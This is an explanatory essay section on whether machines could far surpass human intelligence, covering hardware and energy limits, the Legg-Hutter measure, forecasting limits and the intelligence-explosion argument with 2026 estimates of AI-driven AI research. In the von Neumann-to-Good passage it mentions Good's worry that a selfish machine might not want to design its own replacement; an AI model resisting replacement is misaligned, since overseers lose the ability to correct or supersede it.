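
### Speed, size and parallel work

Computer components are much faster than neurons. A fast neuron fires about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, ten million times as often. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster.

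One tick of a computer's clock does much less than one neuron, so comparing clock speeds doesn't show how much faster a computer could think. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to allow for this by assuming that a circuit needs 1,000 transistor switches in a row to reproduce the effect of one neural signal. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and the page puts the fastest neurons at 100 signals a second, so the circuit would still be 10,000 times faster. Carlsmith cites recordings in which human neurons averaged up to about 340 signals a second, which would reduce the advantage to about 3,000 times.

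The page describes what physics allows, and nobody has built such a machine. It would need separate circuits for every neuron, and it would have to be able to learn, which hard-wired circuits cannot do. Today's chips use the same circuits for many artificial neurons in turn. Their speed advantage over people depends on the task. A language model can read several books in a few seconds, which would take a person days, because it can process many words at once. But it has to write one token at a time, commonly about a hundred a second, while people speak two or three words a second. So the model is thousands of times faster at reading but only tens of times faster at producing words.

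A machine can also be much larger than a brain because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but its size limits its speed. A signal travelling at 120 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in just over a thousandth of a second. Light travels about 375 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be as wide as a small country and still send a signal across itself as quickly as a brain does. To be a thousand times faster, it would have to fit within 375 metres, about the size of a large data centre. To be ten million times faster, it would have to be under 4 centimetres wide. A very large mind therefore cannot also be very fast unless its distant parts seldom need to exchange signals.

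In 1965, Good expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still "need to be ultraparallel", meaning that it would do a huge number of things at once. A processor a million times faster than a neuron could do the work of a million neurons in turn, so even at that speed it would take 86,000 processors to cover the brain's 86 billion neurons. Modern AI hardware has become highly parallel. An H100 chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units, and companies connect these chips by the tens of thousands.

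### Energy and the limits set by physics

Brains use energy far more efficiently than computers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 25 by Herculano-Houzel's estimate, while an H100 chip draws up to 700. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed is right, one H100 does about as much computing as a brain and uses 35 times the power. At his upper estimate, matching a brain would take 100 chips and 3,500 times the power, not counting cooling. Part of the reason may be that neurons add up signals by letting electric charge accumulate, while a digital chip has to switch many transistors to add two numbers. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that analogue computing like the brain's could in principle be more efficient.

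For a single machine, the difference in energy use costs little. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 7 cents an hour for one H100 and 7 dollars an hour for 100 of them, which is less than most skilled workers earn. Buying the chips costs much more. Energy becomes a serious obstacle for millions of machines, because even 200,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, as much as the brains of seven million people.

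Physics sets a minimum for the energy that some kinds of computing need. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A 20-watt brain uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith quotes a higher figure of 1.6 × 10²² from Anders Sandberg, but Sandberg's energy per bit is less than half what the formula gives. He seems to have used a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one.

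Carlsmith's energy-based method uses this limit to set an upper bound on the computing needed to match a brain. He thinks the true figure is unlikely to be higher, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. The limit applies only to erasing information, and a digital computer might need many operations to imitate a process that takes little energy in living tissue. The brain probably uses far more energy than the limit requires. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that cells and synapses use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum.

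Computers also use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 at full power uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, over 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature. A single FLOP erases many bits inside the chip, but even if it erased 10,000, the chip would be using more than 20,000 times the minimum. The limit therefore leaves room for much more efficient machines, though engineers may not find a way to build them.

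Two other limits are much further away. Hans Bremermann calculated that matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Jacob Bekenstein found the maximum amount of information that a region of space can hold, given its size and energy. For an object with the size and mass of a brain, this is about 3 × 10⁴² bits, while Moravec's figure of 100 terabytes is less than 10¹⁵ bits. Bostrom noted that such limits prevent computing power from growing exponentially forever, but he expected the trend to become unreliable long before it reached them. Bremermann's figure treats all of a machine's mass as energy available for computing, so heat and cost will stop engineers long before they approach it.

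## Whether intelligence has room above the human level

Fast hardware and exact copying would multiply whatever ability a machine already had, but they would not make its thinking much better in quality than any person's. Some critics doubt that "smarter" refers to anything a machine could have more of, and others suspect that people are already near the limit of what intelligence can achieve.

### Is "smarter" a single quantity?

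In a 2017 essay for *Wired*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. In Kelly's view, a squirrel, a person and a chess program have different mixtures of abilities and cannot be ranked on a single scale.

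François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in the same year that intelligence is always specific to an environment. He asked whether a human brain would survive for more than a few days in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. A baby's brain has reflexes and expectations that suit a human body and human company, and they would be little use to an octopus. Chollet also cited the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search problems in 1997. According to these theorems, all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

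A learner knows which of eight kinds of mushroom are safe and which are poisonous, and has to guess about two more. The theorem gives equal weight to the four possibilities for those two, whatever the first eight were like, so any guess is right about one of them on average. Under that assumption, a botanist who avoids a mushroom because it looks like a deadly one does no better than someone who tosses a coin or someone who eats it because of the resemblance.

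This is true, but it depends on giving every possible world equal weight, and almost all of them are chaos. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits. Fewer than one in a million of them can be produced by a program more than 20 digits shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs. The rest have almost no pattern for a learner to find. The real world has a great deal of pattern. Mushrooms that look alike, for instance, often contain the same poison.

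The theorem would also imply that people learn no better than mice and that doctors diagnose no better than coin flips. An average with those results does not measure what anyone means by intelligence. Chollet is still right about the weaker point that every learner needs some assumptions about its world and that no set of assumptions is best in every world. But this is no reason to think that the assumptions built into human brains are the best ones for our world.

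### The Legg-Hutter measure

Critics like Kelly would have a harder case if someone could define intelligence as one number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a definition. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summarised them in one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

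Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment. After each action, it sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number. The reward tells the agent what the goal is, in the way that food tells a rat which lever to press.
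- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total never exceeds 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **Σ** means that one adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

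The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra binary digit in the shortest program for the environment, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The measure therefore avoids the no-free-lunch result, which requires all environments to have equal weight.

A toy case with only two environments shows how the sum works. In each, the agent presses one of two buttons, "up" or "down", every round. The reward available is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, for a total of 1. In the steady environment, the agent gets the reward if it presses "up". In the switching environment, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, it gets the reward if it presses a different button from last time, and the first press always earns the reward.

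Suppose the shortest programs for them are 3 and 5 digits long. (Real ones would be longer.) The steady environment then has a weight of 2⁻³ = 1/8, and the switching one has a weight of 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. An agent that always presses "up" earns 1 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so it scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2 ≈ 0.141. The table compares this agent with three others.

| Agent | Steady | Switching | Score | Score if the program lengths were swapped |
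|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| Always presses "up" | 1 | 1/2 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Alternates, starting with "up" | 2/3 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.146 |
| Presses "up" twice, then alternates if the second press earned nothing | 1 | 3/4 | 0.148 | 0.125 |

With the original weights, no agent can beat the one in the last row. That agent is not told which environment it is in, but the steady environment has four times the weight, so it first acts as if it is in that one and changes its behaviour if this turns out to be wrong.

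*AIXI* is the agent that does this with every computable environment at once, and Legg and Hutter define the top of their scale as AIXI's score. It starts by giving each environment a probability of being its actual world, based on the environment's weight, and updates these probabilities after every observation. Before each action, it considers everything that might happen afterwards and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is best only on average. The alternating agent in the table shows why, since it beats the learner in the switching environment only because it happens to do the right thing from the start.

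### What is wrong with the measure

Nobody can calculate the score, because doing so requires finding the shortest program for each environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know which shorter programs eventually finish and which run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents on a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a prototype of such a test for artificial agents in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, though they warned that it was not straightforward to build.

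The ranking also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. An environment that takes 3 digits to describe in one language might take 5 in another. The last column of the table swaps the two lengths, which moves the alternating agent from third place to first, ahead of the agent that was unbeatable before.

Legg and Hutter replied that a short program can translate between any two reasonable languages, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of digits to any description. This limit is weaker than it seems, because with a translator 100 digits long, a weight could change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. Jan Leike and Hutter returned to the problem in a 2015 paper.

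Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so Legg and Hutter take a preference for simple patterns to be part of intelligence.

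*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to success in making decisions, but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the example shows that people admire simple answers but not how much simpler an environment has to be to deserve twice the weight.

The measure can also give strange results. By Legg and Hutter's own account, a program that only records which action has brought reward after each observation scores higher than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it learns something in a great many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. They were unsure whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

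So the formula does not show how far people are from the top of the scale. Genewein and colleagues note that some programs approximate AIXI and keep improving as they get more computing power, without stopping at the human level. But the simplest of these programs would need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement, which makes them useless in practice. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world it is acting in, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI.

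The measure still helps to answer Kelly, because the toy case shows when the choice of weights matters. In both environments, the learner in the last row earns at least as much as the agent that always presses "up", and in one of them it earns more. It therefore ranks higher in both columns, and would with any other weights. A comparison needs an agreed scale only when each side is better at something. Kelly's squirrel is therefore a problem for ranking species in general, but not for the idea of superintelligence. If a machine were better than people at virtually everything they care about, almost any reasonable weighting of the tasks would put it first.

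### Tasks with a ceiling

A machine can only be much better than people at a task if people perform far below the best possible standard. AI Impacts pointed out that people already do some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, as well as they can be done.

Chance can also limit how well any mind performs. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. Even the most intelligent mind could do no better without information about the toss itself. But suppose each coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Two heads then come up in 81 per cent of rounds and one head in only 18 per cent, so a player who notices the bias and guesses two wins more than four times as often as one who keeps guessing one. A better learner can therefore gain a lot by noticing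 the bias sooner.

Nobody knows how well most valuable work could be done. Mathematicians can prove that tic-tac-toe is a draw, but nobody has proved how good a chemist, a negotiator or an investor could be. Experts are also poor judges of this, because the best performance they have seen is usually another person's. When Go programs overtook the best human players, they used strong moves that professionals had long dismissed.

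### How experts see what others miss

Neil Lawrence has argued that uncertainty fundamentally limits intelligence. Small errors in a model of the world grow the further ahead one predicts, and beyond some point extra computing power no longer helps. If good decisions depend on good predictions, a mind far more powerful than ours might not make much better decisions. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, tested this idea against research on human expertise. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions best serve one's goals.

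Experts usually outperform novices without considering more options. Novices weigh every possibility because they don't yet know which details matter. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's account of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but he had compared the scene with a detailed memory of what kitchen fires are normally like.

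People build up such knowledge through practice if they find out whether they were right. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions where experts perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, and others where they perform badly, including clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it rained. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer.

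Feedback is not enough if there is nothing to learn. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that intuition is trustworthy only where stable signs point to what will happen next. They thought medicine and firefighting offer fairly stable signs, while share prices and long-term politics offer almost none. To illustrate the problem, they asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

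### Where forecasting runs out

Sotala's best evidence about this boundary comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The organisers graded the forecasts with *Brier scores*, where lower is better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the event happens, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5.

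At the end of the first year, the best volunteers, or "superforecasters", scored 0.25, while the others scored 0.37. A year later the superforecasters' score fell to 0.07, though some of that improvement may have come from easier questions. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. A newspaper columnist reported that the superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30 per cent, but Sotala warns that the intelligence agencies never confirmed this.

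The superforecaster Bill Flack had to judge whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He first read about whether polonium could still be detectable after so many years, then listed ways it might have got there. Israel or a Palestinian rival could have poisoned Arafat, or someone could have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. He then looked into what each would have required. Sotala thinks a machine could follow the same procedure on a much larger scale, running many lines of research at once and sharing findings between them.

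In the 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala cites Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism, using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less skilled experts named only two causes and mostly followed their political leanings. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, though they are much less flexible than people at combining different kinds of knowledge.

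The superforecasters had ordinary human brains and seldom had special knowledge of the subject, so the typical forecaster must have been well below the highest accuracy possible. We can't infer from this how close the best forecasters came to it. Sotala also reports Tetlock's finding that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. A machine might forecast accurately further ahead, but no one knows how much further.

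Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that nothing suggests people are close to them. Human brains stopped growing because of constraints such as food and the width of the birth canal, and it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at the same point. In the 2016 draft, he notes that weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork and became a skill when meteorology improved. A field that is unpredictable for one forecaster may be predictable for another with better theories and instruments. The draft also suggested that AI might master fields currently too hard for people, but Sotala left this claim out of the revised abstract.

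His reply to Lawrence is convincing on one point, that a machine could be far more effective than people without being able to see years ahead. A good chess player doesn't know how the game will end, but still beats a weaker one by responding better to each position. But the argument from coincidence is weaker in fields where the goal is prediction. Stock prices may already be so close to unpredictable that even a vastly better mind would gain only a small edge, although a small edge can be worth a lot of money.

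### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles that apply to every mind, apart from the physical limits on hardware and the limits on proof that Gödel discovered. One is that nobody can measure anything with perfect precision, and in a chaotic system small errors keep multiplying. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Greater intelligence does not remove this problem, because the missing information has to come from measuring the world, though it might help someone choose plans that work in any weather.

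Other problems are hard even when all the information is available. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. But such limits usually describe the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet by 2006 mathematicians had used computers to find the shortest route through 85,900 points in the layout of a microchip and to prove that no route was shorter. Genewein and colleagues add that approximate solutions often need far less computing than the worst case suggests. For a delivery company, a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest is good enough.

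The need for experiments may hold back a superintelligence more than either of these. Chemists can simulate some reactions, but nobody can simulate a human body, an economy or a society accurately enough to make real experiments unnecessary. Building equipment and growing cells also take time. A smarter researcher could choose better experiments, run more of them at once and learn more from each result. She might even find an early sign in the blood that predicts whether a cancer patient will be alive in five years, but checking that the sign was reliable would still require following patients for five years.

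## The argument that machines would improve their own design

A machine that was better than people at research could work on AI and might design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Writers call this an *intelligence explosion*, and some call it the singularity. It is the best-known reason for expecting machines to go far beyond the human level soon after they reach it.

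### From von Neumann to Good

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine could build one more complicated than itself. Living things suggest that this is possible, since they have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations evolution has produced much more complicated ones. This may seem surprising, because a builder needs a plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry it out. A car factory, for example, is more complicated than a car.

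In lectures at the University of Illinois, von Neumann solved the puzzle by keeping a machine's description separate from the parts that use it. A constructor builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier duplicates the description, and a controller runs both and puts the copy inside the new machine. If the description covers all three parts, the machine reproduces itself. If it also covers an extra device, such as a calculator, the offspring is more complicated than its parent and can reproduce too. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complicated ones, and that the growth in complexity can become explosive.

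Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) count von Neumann's work among the early discussions of an intelligence explosion, but his argument is about complexity, and a more complicated machine is not necessarily more intelligent. Someone also has to write the description of the extra device. Random changes could produce the description instead, as mutations do in evolution, but most would be useless or harmful.

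In a 1959 report for IBM, Good suggested that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and he called the result an explosion. He described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's potential to cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton to cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one.

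Good also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a limit, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons becomes unmanageable, as companies and countries can. He thought such a limit was unlikely. He also recognized that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

His argument of 1965 is much shorter. With its missing step added, it runs:

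1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design, including itself.
4. *Unstated:* each improvement makes the next one no harder to reach.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 has a gap. Thousands of people would probably have built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it could be better than each of them but worse than all of them working together. Running thousands of copies of the machine would help close this gap.

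Step 4 is more doubtful. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this endless series is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the machine that started it. Steps 1 to 3 are compatible with this series, so they don't guarantee the explosion that Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow.

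### Chalmers's version

Chalmers set out the argument so that critics could say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the *equivalence* premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the *extension* premise).
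3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the *amplification* premise).
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defends the equivalence premise with the arguments from brain emulation and evolution. The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not give people more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, because making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning method or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which makes the extension premise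 easier to accept than it was in 2010.

The amplification premise restates Good's argument. Chalmers spells out the step that argument leaves out, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough.

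Chalmers lists the ways in which the explosion might fail to happen:

| Obstacle | What would stop the explosion |
|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | People are already close to the highest possible intelligence. |
| Failure of takeoff | Higher intelligence is possible, but people cannot create it. |
| Diminishing returns | Each generation adds less than the one before. |
| Weak correlation | An ability that feeds on itself, such as programming, brings few other abilities with it. |
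| Situational defeaters | A disaster, or a shortage of resources such as energy or money, stops the work. |
| Motivational defeaters | People or machines do not want to build the next system, or somebody prevents them. |

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the first three, but thinks that motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion. He replies to the worry about diminishing returns that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone had explored Turing's field. It does not show how much a slightly cleverer person would add to a field in which thousands of able people have worked for decades.

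Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. It requires only some ability, which might be programming, that increases a system's capacity to create systems with more of the same ability. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, programming ability could explode whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. Whether ability in science or diplomacy would also improve depends on how closely it is tied to programming ability.

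### The mathematics of an explosion

A simple equation shows how much depends on the missing step:

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

Here I is a machine's intelligence, and dI/dt is its rate of growth. The constant c sets the pace at the start, and k measures how strongly the machine's current intelligence affects that rate. Smarter machines improve themselves much faster if k is high, but the growing difficulty of the work cancels out much of that advantage if k is low.

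Suppose that intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 per cent a year, so c is 0.1. After t years, it would be:

| | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | (1 + 0.05t)² | e^(0.1t) | 1 / (1 − 0.1t) |
| After 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| After 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| After 9.9 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| After 20 years | 4 | 7.39 | (infinite at 10 years) |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 612 years | 69 years | 9.99 years |

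When k is ½, intelligence keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows from 10 per cent a year to 5 by year 20. When k is 1, growth stays at 10 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. When k is 2, the percentage rate rises with intelligence itself, and the formula reaches infinity after ten years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Any k above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time.

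That time can still be long. If k is 1.1, the formula takes 100 years to reach infinity. It reaches 1,000 in about 50 years, compared with 69 years for ordinary exponential growth. So even if k were proven to be above 1, an explosion might not come soon.

The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as its logarithm. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 in three successive years grow exponentially, but their logarithms, 1, 2 and 3, grow linearly. The equation is most useful when I stands for something people can count, such as computing power or the number of researchers.

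Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used quantities of this kind. He supposed that machines had become as good as human computer scientists and that somebody kept buying more of them. If N is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, his model is:

dN/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × N

The first equation means that a yearly budget R adds more artificial researchers when computing is cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Both N and x start at 1. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, while one twice as large would double it every two. Together the equations give:

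dN/dt = A × (N² − 1)/2 + R

The N² makes this behave like the k = 2 case once N is large. For budgets of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, Solomonoff gave 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years until N becomes infinite. Each figure is about a tenth of a year longer than his equation implies. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long. He estimated that after forty years of falling prices, 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars. Spending another 10 million a year would correspond to the budget of 0.1.

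Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years instead of an infinite number of researchers. Even this prediction depends on the second equation, in which doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however much they have already discovered.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

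The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against assumptions of this kind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing faster until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and more cautious. In the United States, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips are an even more relevant case. Their capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end companies needed about 18 times as much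 research effort to keep up that pace. In Solomonoff's model, that much extra effort should have made chips improve 18 times as fast.

This is strong evidence against Solomonoff's equation, but it does not rule out an explosion. In those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times, so effort had to double about once for every five doublings in capacity. If programs running on those chips did all the research, five doublings would allow the same number of chips to run 32 times as many researchers, while keeping up the pace would take only twice as many. Progress would speed up even though each idea was harder to find than the last. An explosion therefore depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

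The calculation assumes that chip research requires only thinking, but engineers also have to build factories and test their designs. This raises Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks, which *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, explains with the rule that no algorithm can run faster than its slowest component. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and one month of laboratory work. A machine that did the thinking instantly would finish in one month, ten times as fast, but an even cleverer machine could not finish sooner unless it shortened the laboratory work.

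*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether feedback could overcome both problems. Its model includes several areas of research that help one another and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if machines took over new tasks fast enough. The result shows that bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas do not make an explosion impossible. It is much weaker evidence that one will happen, because nobody knows how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

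Thorstad also argues that a period of fast growth is poor evidence that fast growth will last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population was growing hyperbolically and would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern continued. It is now about eight billion and growing more slowly. Population also had a feedback loop, since more people could produce more food and more inventions, but the loop weakened when parents chose to have fewer children. Thorstad concludes that believers in an explosion need very strong evidence, and that until they provide it people should think an explosion unlikely. His argument is convincing against anyone who just assumes that past growth will continue. It applies less to a case in which machines could do all AI research, since progress would then no longer need a growing human workforce, a need that has limited earlier technologies.

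It is also unclear how much a larger workforce of machines would help. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with *n* times the computing power would produce much more than *n* times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far more completely than people can. Interconnects' essay *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts that adding agents and computing power to a problem will lead to more loss and repetition, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential. Identical copies are especially likely to repeat one another's work. Solomonoff's suggestion may apply better to one large mind than to many separate programs.

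### Measuring the feedback loop

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for economists to try to measure the effect. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are good enough to speed up progress without any growth in the number of human researchers or computers. This is the same condition as k being above 1, with the efficiency of AI software in place of intelligence.

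They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their calculation works like this:

1. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, so the same result takes a third as much computing as the year before.
2. Research effort, including people and computers for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. On this evidence, tripling the effort triples the efficiency.
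3. Tripling the efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
4. To keep the loop going without outside help, those 7 points would have to triple research effort. Each point would therefore have to raise it by about 15 per cent.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used reports from staff at the AI company Anthropic. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 model scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. The researchers therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

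The conclusion is fragile because some of the numbers are very uncertain. They cite another estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year, and a survey of technical workers who reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The table shows the same formula's results with these numbers. A result above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Gain in productivity over the 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency improves tenfold each year |
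|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Total research effort also rises by less than staff speed, because staff still need computers for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for work other than final training runs. However, the loop could have been stronger at the end of the period than the average over 16 points, if the latest models helped researchers much more than earlier ones.

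Other evidence from the companies shows AI doing more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, while models from 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August.

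These figures are better evidence of how much researchers use AI than of how much faster AI improves. A program can be longer without being better, and a researcher may spend 600 dollars a day on experiments that lead nowhere. Even a clear acceleration would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because companies are also buying far more computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether each infection causes more than one other. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1 if something other than the loop drives it, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

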